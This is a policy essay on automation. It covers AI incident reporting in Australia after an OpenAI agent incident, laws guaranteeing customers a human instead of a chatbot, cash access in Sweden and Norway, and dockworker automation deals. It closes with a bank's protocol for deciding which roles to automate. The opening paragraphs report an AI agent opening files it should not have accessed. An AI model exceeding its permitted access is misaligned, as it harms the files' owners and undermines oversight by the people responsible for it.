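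So a known organisation explained the incident and took steps to correct it, and no junior employee took the blame. But the consequences were slight. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty. Ministers had at first said the incident raised questions about whether the company had broken the law. The government was not fully open about its own part. In November it published the recommendations of a rapid review but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

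The public learned of the incident only because OpenAI reviewed its old records and chose to disclose it, which is more troubling than the missing penalty. A crash leaves an injured person and usually a witness, but the owner of files that an agent should not have opened may notice nothing, so the company that ran the agent may be the only one able to report it.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A new regulator will follow, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which seems fair if the incidents would otherwise go undiscovered.

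The government will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious wrong. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company whose people pay bribes is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent them. If lawmakers copied this offence for AI, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw what the agent did. The trial would focus on the precautions the company took beforehand, such as how closely it monitored the agent and how soon it checked the records.

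## Customer service and cash: the ability to refuse the automated option

A customer of a company that uses a chatbot ought to have more choice than a pedestrian, who cannot refuse to share the road with a driverless car. The customer can take her business elsewhere or complain until somebody helps her. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving *exit* and complaining *voice*. Exit can also mean staying with the company but refusing to use its chatbot. A telephone line answered by a person lets her do this and gives her someone to complain to.

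Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's state railway, the customers who cared most about good service switched to them. With its most persistent critics gone and the government covering its losses, the railway had little reason to improve.

A legal right to refuse a machine is of little use if it is too hard to exercise. Suppose a customer wants to dispute a charge of €20, and the only alternative to a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding her is an hour on hold. If she values her time at €15 an hour, she gains at most €5, and she may lose the dispute. Many people would give up and pay. The right is also of little use if the nearest counter is an hour's drive away or the company has closed it.

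### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets online shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant in early 2024. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, settled problems in less than 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. OpenAI, which supplied the model, published several of these figures on its website.

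Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. Then, in May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (The Star, 2025). *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* (PYMNTS) quotes him as saying customers should know "there will be always a human if you want".

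This reversal was smaller than it sounds. People had presumably kept handling the third of chats that the assistant did not. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was not replacing employees who left, although it was hiring freelance customer service agents.

Average customer satisfaction can hold steady even if service on the hardest problems gets worse. New York City's consumer agency cites older research by the consultancy Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes, according to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*. At those rates, a chatbot handling 90 returns and 10 billing disputes would resolve 54% of cases overall, and the company might not notice that it failed in more than eight disputes out of ten. Klarna's averages may have hidden a similar gap. Repeat inquiries fall when customers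 give up, as well as when their problems are solved.

Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Customer Experience Dive the lesson was that AI should augment human agents, not replace them. But she recommends automating routine work and making it easy to reach a person, which is closer to the preservation approach.

ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski later said human customer service would always be "a VIP thing". That is hard to reconcile with offering a human to anyone who wants one. If Klarna gave its best customers human agents and everyone else the chatbot, it would no longer hear complaints about the chatbot from the customers it most wanted to please. The Nigerian railway lost its critics in much the same way.

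### Laws on reaching a person

Spain and California have decided not to leave this to companies. The main rules and proposals compare as follows.

| Rule | Status | Who must offer a person | How customers reach one | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | In force; companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt | Basic services of any size, and other large companies | On request at any point; 95% of requests within three minutes, on average | Yearly outside audits and consumer-law penalties |
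| California, AB 1609 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Companies with revenue above $500 million | Within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |
| US Senate bill | Introduced July 2025 | Businesses that use AI to serve US consumers | Immediate transfer to a person in the United States | Federal Trade Commission; yearly certification |
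| New York City rule | Proposed October 2026 | Businesses in general | A single button or command | Restitution, and fines from $525 |

Under the Spanish law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), a company may not use a chatbot or answering machine as its only form of customer service. A call counts as answered only once the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person, so a recorded greeting does not satisfy the three-minute rule. The company may not cut callers off because the wait is long, or ask how satisfied they are before it has resolved the problem. A customer who is unhappy with the first person can ask for a supervisor. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

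The three-minute standard still allows long waits. A company with a million requests a year can let 50,000 people wait more than three minutes, and they may all be calling on the same day. Banks and other financial companies mainly follow separate rules, and the law's audits and penalties do not apply to them. Their own supervisors handle enforcement.

California's law is less strict. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. An earlier version gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person, according to Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The final version allows fifteen minutes and requires only a "good faith" effort, for which commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance are enough. Customers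 cannot sue under the law itself, but National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* suggests they may be able to base a claim on a violation under the state's unfair competition law.

Fifteen minutes may be too slow for many of the people the law is meant to help. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers. Of these, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But the detailed answers imply that only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes, and about 13% would wait eleven minutes or more. Survey answers are a rough guide to behaviour, but these suggest that a long queue can push most customers back to the chatbot even if no one denies them a person. The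 option of an appointment is therefore more useful than it looks, because customers can do something else while they wait.

Business groups object to the time limits. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a fixed limit would push agents to rush one caller to reach the next. In a letter from a coalition it led, it also asked lawmakers to let AI try to solve a problem before a person had to step in (CalChamber, 2026). The objection to time limits has some force, since a regulator that measures only waiting time will shorten waits but perhaps also encourage rushed answers. Measuring how many problems stay solved would help. Letting AI try first is reasonable for a lost password, but less so for someone disputing a debt, who may have good reason to want a person from the start.

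Some supporters of these laws want to protect jobs. A call-centre union sponsored the California bill. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would also penalise employers that move call centres abroad, and CBS News reports that its sponsor, Senator Ruben Gallego, wants to protect the roughly three million Americans who work in call centres. That is a legitimate aim, but a customer with a wrong bill needs someone with the authority to correct it, and where that person works matters little to her.

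### Cash in Sweden and Norway

The California committee quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman describing AI customer support that "does not make mistakes". If he is right, few people will ask to speak to a person, and those who do will need a service that almost everyone else has stopped using. People who pay with cash in Scandinavia are already in that position.

In 2010, about 40% of Swedes paid for their most recent purchase in cash, and now only about 10% do. In Norway the share is even lower. The decline reinforces itself, because shops stop taking cash when few customers offer it, customers stop carrying it when shops refuse it, and banks close counters that hardly anyone visits. A person who never wanted to switch may lose the option of using cash because of other people's choices.

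Swedish banknotes are legal tender, but shops have long been able to refuse them by putting up a sign, because the law lets buyer and seller agree on another way to pay. Since 2021 the largest banks have had to provide enough places to withdraw cash that all but 0.3% of the population live within 25 kilometres of one. That can still mean a 50-kilometre round trip, which is hard for a pensioner without a car, and the cash is useless if the shop refuses it. In December 2024 a government inquiry proposed requiring some businesses and public bodies to accept cash. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, wants this requirement for essentials such as food and medicine.

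Norway went further by strengthening consumers' existing right to pay in cash, which was unclear and which many shops ignored. Since 1 October 2024, businesses that sell to consumers on their premises and take other kinds of payment there have had to accept cash for purchases up to 20,000 kroner, and the authorities can fine those that refuse. Vending machines and unstaffed premises are exempt. The exemption is understandable, because someone has to count the money, but it allows a shop to escape the duty by automating completely.

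The Norwegian government gave two reasons. It estimated that about 600,000 people, in a country of 5.5 million, make little use of digital services. It also wanted a fallback for power cuts and cyber-attacks. The justice minister at the time, Emilie Enger Mehl, argued that cash would not work in an emergency if nobody had been using or accepting it beforehand. Shops would have no change in the till and customers would have no notes at home. Sweden's government also advises households to use cash regularly and keep at least a week's supply.

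The advice to keep cash at home is sound. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card terminals and cash machines stopped working at the same time, so people could pay only with the cash they already had. But cash doesn't help if a shop's other equipment has failed. In July 2021 a cyber-attack disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which closed about 800 shops. A government that wants people to be able to pay with cash in emergencies also has to make sure that shops can add up a bill and open the till without a network.

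### What an unpopular alternative costs

A counter, a telephone team or a network of cash machines costs a good deal to run however few people use it. Leaving aside the extra cost of each transaction,

cost per user = fixed yearly cost ÷ number of users

Suppose a manual channel costs 1 million a year. If the number of users falls from a million to ten thousand, the cost per user rises from 1 to 100. A manager who looks at the cost per user will want to close the channel, although its total cost has not changed.

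Who pays therefore largely determines whether the channel survives. If the company charges the remaining ten thousand users 100 each, half of them may leave, and the other half will then have to pay 200. If it spreads the cost over all its million customers, everyone pays 1, however few people use the channel. Spain has chosen the second method for customer service, which must be free apart from the price of an ordinary phone call. This seems fair when the company has saved money by moving most people to a machine, because part of the saving can pay for serving the people who cannot use it. Those people are often the least able to pay a fee. According to the preamble to the Spanish law, digital skills are weaker among people who are older, poorer or live in small towns, and many municipalities have no bank branch.

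Such a subsidy may protect choice or waste, depending on who still uses the channel. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 users are unable to use the automated service and the rest just prefer the old one, the company spends 1,000 a year for each person who needs the channel. It might help those people better by sending somebody to their homes, but it would have to find out who they were, and making people prove that they cannot use a computer is humiliating. For extra help, the Spanish law presumes that customers are vulnerable if they say so. Some people will take advantage of this, but that probably costs less than investigating everyone.

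People who never use the channel may also want it as insurance. If the other 990,000 customers would each pay 2 a year for a backup, the total of 1.98 million would justify the channel's cost even if nobody else needed it. But the backup is worth paying for only if it could serve them all on the day the machines failed, and a telephone team large enough for ten thousand people could not serve a million. Cash works better as a backup, provided people keep some at home. Since everyone benefits from being able to buy food during an outage, there is a good case for taxpayers to bear part of the cost.

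### Whether competition is enough

Klarna went back to promising customers access to a person, though no law required it. This is some evidence that competition can give customers a way out of automated service, since a shopper who dislikes Klarna can usually pay by card instead. Software companies have also responded to demand. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce said in March 2025, well before California's law, that companies could set its AI customer service agent to hand over to a person.

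But customers rarely know how good a company's support is until something goes wrong, so a company can lose quality for a long time before it loses sales. Hirschman also warned that competition can leave firms merely swapping dissatisfied customers. If every phone company relies on the same kind of chatbot, each will lose some angry customers and gain about as many from its rivals, and none will have much reason to hire more staff. Competition also does little to keep cash usable, because one shop that accepts it cannot keep the banks' counters open on its own.

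The case for a legal right is therefore strongest where people cannot switch to another company. Spain's law partly follows this principle by covering water, electricity and rail companies of any size. California's exempts credit bureaus, according to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), even though people cannot choose which bureau keeps a file on them or go elsewhere if that file contains an error.

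## Dock work: a ban on automation and a share of its gains

Unlike customers moved to a chatbot, dockworkers often have a say in who gets the money automation saves, because they can stop a port and a waiting ship is expensive. American dockworkers have used this power both to share in the gains and to restrict automation. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers change how they handled cargo in return for a fund, a promise of no layoffs, and early retirement. In 2025 the union on the East and Gulf Coasts ratified a contract that bans full automation and requires an operator for certain new cranes.

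### What the West Coast union sold in 1960

Before containers, longshoremen moved most cargo by hand, and the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had won rules that kept many of them on each job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes some of these rules. A gang had eight men in the ship's hold, four working while four rested. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to touch the dock and go onto another pallet before going aboard. For many goods, a load in the crane's sling could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds.

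According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union saw trucks and railways taking over coastal trade and thought change was inevitable. In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that these rules gave its members.

In 1960 the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* with the union. Employers bought the right to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. The minimum crew in the hold fell from eight to four, but was six or eight when men moved cargo by hand. The weight limit still applied only to loads that longshoremen built in the old way. Employers still could not speed up the individual worker, and the union could file a grievance if it thought a job had become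 too heavy.

The employers paid $5 million a year into the fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. They also promised that automation would not lead to layoffs. A fully registered longshoreman could get the following from the fund.

| Benefit | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Pay guarantee | A top-up if men in his group averaged under 140 hours in four weeks because of new methods, but not because of a slump in trade |
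| Retirement | $7,920 at 65 after 25 years' service, or $220 a month for three years if he left at 62 |
| Disability | Up to $7,920 |
| Death | Up to $5,000 for his family |

At the average labour cost in 1960, $7,920 was worth about 1,900 hours of work, or roughly a year's pay. The union and the employers could also agree to make older men retire early, and each man then got an extra $100 a month until he was 65. Employers were paying for peace as well as flexibility, since every day of a forbidden strike reduced what they owed the fund by up to $13,650.

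### Cargo, hours and pay afterwards

Keesling's figures, which come from the employers' association, show what happened on the docks over the next 17 years.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Total labour cost | Labour cost per ton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $98 million | $4.94 |
| 1965 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 1.09 | $130 million | $4.85 |
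| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $137 million | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $187 million | $3.31 |

Hours fell by about 11% between 1960 and 1962, but the ports were handling more cargo each year, and by 1965 hours were slightly above their 1960 level. Nobody needed the pay guarantee, and in 1966 the fund had $13 million left over, out of which 8,726 men received $1,223 each. The big fall in work came later, with containers. By 1977 longshoremen were moving nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960 in half the hours. Consumer prices had roughly doubled by then, so the total labour bill was worth about as much as in 1960. It was paid for half as much work, and men who still had a full week's work did very well.

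These numbers do not show how much the agreement contributed. Keesling warns that tons per hour is a crude measure when the type of cargo is changing, and containers would presumably have reached the West Coast without this deal, though perhaps after more strikes.

In the early years, some of the gain came from harder work. According to the trade publication AJOT, the union complained that employers were raising workloads without mechanising, and in 1963 it demanded forklifts and other machinery. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967), a hostile account in a socialist journal, reports that the accident rate on the West Coast docks rose by 20% in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast's fell slightly. A fund that appears to share the gains from machines may partly be paying workers for a faster and more dangerous job.

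The $29 million that employers paid into the fund also looks low in hindsight. Keesling cites an estimate that employers had gained a net $120 million from the agreement by 1966. If that was after their payments into the fund, the fund received about a fifth of the total gain ($29 million of $149 million). Workers also gained from wage rises, but they would probably have won some of those without the agreement.

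### Who the fund left out

The memorandum limits the benefits to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, the union's established members, known as A men. Below them were the B men, who worked on the docks regularly but got the jobs the A men did not want, and then casuals hired by the day. According to Weir, the B men paid union dues but had no vote, and at meetings in San Francisco they had to sit in a separate part of the balcony. Everyone's work added to the fund, but B men, casuals and anyone who became an A man after 1960 got nothing from it.

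In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the San Francisco docks. Weir says the men had secret hearings without knowing the charges, and that more than four-fifths of them were Black. His account of the motives warrants some caution, because he plainly detested Harry Bridges, the union's president. But the exclusion from the fund is in the text of the agreement.

Even the voters were less enthusiastic about a second agreement in 1966, which raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the pay guarantee. Weir reports that 42% of the union's longshoremen voted against it, and that it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but won in San Francisco, where pensioners could vote.

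When containers cut into their work, the longshoremen struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974), the settlement guaranteed A men pay for 36 hours a week. B men finally got protection too, with guaranteed pay for 18 hours. The guarantees were capped at a total cost to employers of $5.2 million a year. A tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed near the port was supposed to help pay for them, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months.

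The West Coast has mostly kept to this kind of bargain since. In 2002 employers won the right to use new technology that eliminated 400 or more clerks' jobs, and in return guaranteed all unionised dockworkers a job until retirement, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. The union would shrink as its members retired. Later contracts allowed automated terminals. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) gives average earnings in 2024 of $243,000 for registered members who worked full time. This figure comes from employers and excludes casuals and everyone with less than a full year's hours, but it suggests that automation has not impoverished the workers the agreement covered.

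### The East and Gulf Coast contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union, has been much more hostile to automation. Its president, Harold Daggett, called it "a major threat" to dockworkers' jobs around the world in a speech quoted by S&P Global (2023). The union struck for three days in October 2024. It broke off talks in November because the employers had proposed language on semi-automated equipment (Angell, 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*). Members ratified a six-year contract on 25 February 2025 (Progressive Railroading, 2025, *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX*), with nearly 99% voting in favour (Schuler, 2025, *Done Deal*). The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports (FreightWaves, *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*).

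USMX's *Master Contract*, named after the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, contains these rules on technology. They run until 30 September 2030.

| Subject | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Full automation | No new fully automated terminals and no equipment "devoid of human interaction" |
| Cranes that load and unload ships | No remote operation |
| New cranes that stack containers in the yard | Remote operation allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once |
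| Other new technology | No purchase until the two sides agree on staffing or an arbitrator decides |
| Breaches | $10,000 a day, paid to the local workers' royalty fund |

The contract also bars AI from doing clerical work, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.

The previous contract already banned full automation. It also barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree" (Fortune, 2024). Under the 2025 contract, an employer who wants new technology must give notice and bargain locally for 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to binding arbitration. The union can delay a machine by about seven months, but it cannot be sure of stopping one unless the contract bans it outright. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* warns that semi-automation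 still threatens jobs under these terms.

The rule on yard cranes is a clear example of the augmentation approach. The contract requires the operator to control both the vertical and the horizontal movement of the cargo, and commits both sides to finding technology that helps the operator do it. Without the rule, one person at a screen could oversee several cranes that ran mostly on their own. According to an appendix, which cites no measurements, a skilled operator with cameras, sensors and anti-sway controls can place containers two inches apart about as precisely as an automated crane.

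This coast has a fund too, financed since 1960 by a royalty of $1 a ton that shipping lines pay on containers ILA members did not pack or unpack. There are now four such royalties, worth $4.50 a ton in most trades. Two top up dockworkers' wages and two pay for their health care. So the ILA has collected a share of the gains from containers for as long as it has fought other machines, and it can do both because employers need its members to work the ships.

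New workers do better under this contract than under the West Coast agreement of 1960, whose fund permanently excluded later entrants. Those who join after October 2026 start at $30 an hour, compared with $54 for experienced colleagues, but reach the top rate after four years if they work at least 800 hours each year.

### Whether automated ports are more productive

The employers said they wanted only equipment that some ports already used. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern yard cranes. The employers add that this produced "an equal increase in hours worked". They meant this to reassure the union, and perhaps it should. If hours rose as fast as volume, each hour of work moved no more containers than before. The cranes seem to have saved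 land, by stacking containers more tightly, but hardly any labour. Saving land could be worth a lot to a port hemmed in by a city.

International comparisons offer little evidence that full automation makes ports more productive. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15% to 35%, but that productivity fell by 7% to 15%, when terminals had expected it to rise. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Both reports are several years old, and better software may have improved results since then. They also compare ports that differ in labour costs, land and traffic.

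The employers and the union each commissioned research on the same automated terminals in southern California. Nacht and Henry (2022), paid by the employers, found that union members' paid hours there had risen 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at other terminals in the area. The Economic Roundtable (2022), funded by the union, estimated that automation had eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year. Both findings can be true, because a terminal that attracts more cargo may employ more people than before but far fewer than it would have needed with the old equipment.

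If automated ports cost less to run but move containers no faster, most of the benefit comes from paying fewer people. Everyone else then benefits only if the port passes the saving on.

### Dividing a saving of 10 million

Suppose a terminal can buy a crane system that would save it 10 million a year after paying for itself. Of this, 8 million is the pay of 50 operators it would no longer need, at 160,000 each. The other 2 million comes from using less land and fuel. The operators could earn 100,000 each in other work, or 5 million in all. Competition forces the terminal to pass half of its savings to shippers, the companies whose goods are in the containers.

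Under a staffing rule, the terminal installs the cranes but keeps all 50 operators, so it saves only 2 million. Under a negotiated fund, the operators leave and the terminal pays them 4 million a year between them. Compared with having no new cranes, the result in millions a year is:

| | Staffing rule | Fund of 4 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 0 | −8 + 5 + 4 = +1 |
| Employer | +1 | +3 |
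| Shippers | +1 | +3 |
| Total | +2 | +7 |

The fund produces 5 million more because the operators are doing other useful work. Sacking them would not by itself have created that money, because their 8 million in wages would just have gone to the employer and the shippers.

The two sides can both gain from any fund between 3 and 8 million. If *w* is the operators' present pay and *a* is what they could earn elsewhere, the fund *F* has to satisfy

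*w* − *a* < *F* < *w*

The operators would prefer the staffing rule to a fund below 3 million, and the employer would prefer it to a fund above 8 million. If the operators could find no other work, *a* would be zero and only a fund of 8 million would make up for their wages, so there would be nothing to bargain over. The West Coast agreement worked partly because growing trade gave the men other work on the same docks.

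The table leaves out the next generation. A staffing rule protects the post, so when an operator retires, someone else gets a job at 160,000. The fund pays only the 50 people who hold the posts now. Once they have all retired, 50 other people who could have earned 160,000 on the cranes will be earning 100,000 elsewhere. Together they will lose 3 million a year, without ever having had a vote. The staffing rule is therefore more generous to the 50 people who will get those jobs, though it does nothing for the many others who would have liked one.

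A fund could cover some of this. The terminal could pay 6 million, with 4 million for the operators and 2 million for younger workers' training or wages. The terminal and the shippers would both still do better than under the staffing rule. But the operators would have to ask for 2 million for younger workers when they could have tried to get that money for themselves.

### Taxing machines, steering them, or sharing what they earn

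Most workers whose tasks AI takes over don't have dockworkers' power to shut down ports, so a government would have to secure limits on automation or a share of its gains for them, as the unions did for dockworkers. It could tax the machines, encourage different kinds of machines, or let firms automate freely and redistribute the resulting income.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning work out when a tax on machines makes sense. If a government could compensate each loser directly at no cost, it should leave machines untaxed and share out the larger output. In practice it mostly has to rely on taxing income, which discourages work. A tax on robots can then help by raising the wages of workers who compete with them. Using American evidence, they estimate that the best tax would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation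 spreads, even while inequality grows.

A tax in that range would cost the terminal much less than a staffing rule. If the crane system in the example cost 100 million, the tax would be at most 3.7 million, whereas the rule costs the terminal 8 million every year. Costinot and Werning's tax is worthwhile because robots tend to hurt people with modest wages. So this gives little reason to protect fully registered dockworkers on six-figure incomes from cranes, though it might give some reason to help casual workers.

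Korinek and Stiglitz ask a broader question in *Steering Technological Progress*, about which inventions a society should encourage when redistribution is costly. They conclude that steering innovation towards technology that raises demand for workers is more valuable the worse the safety net is. The crane example can illustrate this. Suppose there is another system that keeps all 50 operators and helps them work better, saving 4 million a year. The automated system gives everyone except the operators 10 million and costs the operators 3 million. If the government can compensate them, and each unit of compensation costs other people *k* units, the others are left with

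10 − 3*k*

If redistribution costs nothing (*k* = 1), they keep 7 million, and the automated system is better. At *k* = 2 they keep 4 million, and the two systems are equally good. If compensation costs more than that, or if the government will never pay it, society should prefer the system that saves less.

A dockworkers' fund probably has a low *k*, because employers and the union know exactly whose work has gone. A government would find it much harder to tell which office workers had lost income because of AI. This difficulty makes steering more attractive for AI than it was for cranes, provided that officials can recognise the better technology in advance, which is also hard. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the value of steering rises as technology reduces the value of labour, but past a certain point it falls, and society has to rely more on redistribution.

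Acemoglu has less faith in redistribution. In an essay for Boston Review, he wrote that building shared prosperity mainly on it "is a fantasy", and argued for redirecting AI. According to a reply in the same magazine, he has ruled out redistribution only for a world in which most people have no work, which he does not expect himself, and it might be quite feasible if 15% or 20% of people were without work. The reply also criticizes him for planning only for success, using his own comparison with climate change, where governments try to limit warming and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent.

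They also disagree about what work is for. Acemoglu thinks people need meaningful employment to have a purpose in society. According to the reply, anyone who believes this should consider a state job guarantee, but the premise is doubtful. It cites figures showing that 53% of American workers are "not engaged" in their jobs and another 13% are "actively disengaged". But half of American workers also say they get a sense of identity from their job, which suggests that many would lose more than income if they lost it.

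The reply seems right to say that a government should prepare for both outcomes, and the dockworkers show that it need not choose between them. Their union, the ILA, restricts some machines and collects royalties on cargo moved by other machines. But their experience partly supports Acemoglu, because they won a share of the gains through their ability to withhold their labour. People who had already lost their work would have to rely on voters' goodwill.

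### People outside the bargain

The exclusions of 1960 had causes besides members' selfishness. A union has a legal and practical duty to the people it represents, and its leaders need their votes. Future workers do not yet know that they have anything to lose. Shrinking a workforce through retirement is therefore the easiest concession for a union to make, since no current member loses his job. Employers like it too, because they have fewer people to pay each year.

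Truck drivers, warehouse workers and shoppers are also affected, and neither side in the negotiations represents them. When the ILWU demanded that its own members pack containers near the docks, it was trying to take work from another union, the Teamsters. When an employer passes the cost of a staffing rule on to shippers, shoppers pay some of it, including many who earn far less than a crane operator.

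Recent proposals for sharing the gains from AI try to include these people. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's labour committee, where Senator Bernie Sanders leads the minority, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. It calls for a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines, and for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. The shorter week would spread the benefit among people who keep their jobs, much as the old longshore gangs spread the work, and the tax could fund help for people who lose theirs.

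Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) lists ideas from outside economists without endorsing them, including a tax on computing power or on the text AI systems produce, and a national fund that owns stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Companies that might have to pay for such schemes have an interest in how they are designed, and may prefer a fund set up far in the future to a tax that starts next year.

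A citizens' fund would correct the worst fault of the 1960 agreement, because nobody would need the right registration card to benefit. But it would pay each person very little. If the terminal's 4 million were split equally among a million residents of the region, each would get 4 a year, including an operator who had lost 60,000 in pay. A government that wants to protect both displaced workers and the wider public would need to pay the workers for a time and give the public a permanent share.

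## Written tests for deciding which tasks to hand over

Most employers don't have to bargain with a union as strong as the dockworkers' before they automate. They usually compare the cost of a person with the cost of the software, which leaves out skill, rights, accountability and exit. In 2026 several researchers wrote fuller tests that an organisation could apply to one role or practice at a time.

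### Santander's five gates

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues at the AI Lab of Santander, a Spanish bank, published their protocol in July 2026. It is a research proposal and does not represent the bank's policy. The protocol is the most precise of these tests because anyone with the same inputs can recalculate the answer.

An analyst fills in a form about a role, and fixed formulas turn the entries into four scores between 0 and 1. A higher score means automating the role is riskier. The role then has to pass five gates in order, and the first failure decides the outcome. A role that passes all five gets a final check on the weighted average of its scores.

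| Gate | What counts | Passes if | Outcome if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Net benefit | Savings, or other gains the bank can put a figure on | At least 15% | Preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge erosion (TKE) | Judgement that is hard to write down, slow to rebuild and costly to get wrong | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience reduction (RR) | Lack of a manual backup, other systems that depend on the role | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
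| 4. Regulatory exposure (RE) | Effects on customers, laws requiring human review, past sanctions | Below 0.70 | Hybrid |
| 5. Loss of social capital (SCD) | Personal contact, the bank's image, staff morale, number of employees | Below 0.70 | Augment |
| Composite check | Weighted average of the four scores | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

"Preserve" means a person keeps doing the work. "Augment" means AI assists and a person decides. "Hybrid" means AI does the work and a person supervises. "Automate" applies to a role that passes every test, and the bank re-evaluates that role every quarter.

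Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try this on four stylised back-office roles. They assume that automation would halve the cost of each, so a simple cost comparison would favour automating them all. Invoice entry passes every gate. Sorting technical failures by urgency fails on resilience, with a score of 0.82, because there is no manual backup and five other systems depend on it. Coaching managers fails on social capital, with a score of 0.83, because managers expect a human coach. Approving major designs for the bank's systems fails on tacit knowledge, with a score of 0.80, because most cases are exceptions and the work requires ten years' experience.

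### How the scores work

The score for tacit knowledge is

TKE = 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3·IR + 0.3·CM

Codifiability, κ (kappa), is the extent to which someone could write down the judgement the role requires. Fully documented work with no exceptions has a κ of 1 and adds nothing to the risk. Irreversibility, IR, rises with the years of experience and months of training a replacement would need, and is higher if only a few people have the knowledge. Criticality, CM, rises with the damage an error would do and the number of other tasks that depend on the role.

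For a role that needs five years' experience and a good deal of expert judgement, and in which errors do serious damage, the paper gives κ = 0.41, IR = 0.44 and CM = 0.64. So

TKE = 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.56

This passes the gate. The composite check is meant for roles that come close to failing several gates without failing any. The formula is

composite = 0.30·TKE + 0.25·RR + 0.30·RE + 0.15·SCD

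If all four scores are 0.65, each passes its 0.70 gate. But the weights add up to 1, so the composite is also 0.65. That is above 0.60, so the role becomes hybrid. This seems sensible, since a role that is nearly too risky in four ways is still risky overall.

The numbers are less scientific than they look. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that the weights and thresholds come from a consensus among the lab's own experts, and that a comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. They also report that the outcomes for three of their four roles would withstand a rise of at least 14% in the threshold that decided them, and that invoice entry would pass in any case, but they wrote the role profiles themselves.

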